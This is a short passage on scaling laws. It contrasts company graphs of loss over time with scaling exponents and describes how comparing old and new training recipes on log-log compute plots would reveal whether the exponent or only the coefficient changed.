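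*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since added a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. But both companies' graphs plot loss against time, whereas a scaling exponent describes how loss changes with compute, data or size. To measure the exponent, a company would have to train several sizes of model with its old recipe and several with its new one, then plot reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes. Parallel lines would mean that only the coefficient had changed. If the lines moved apart as compute grew, the new recipe would have a better exponent.
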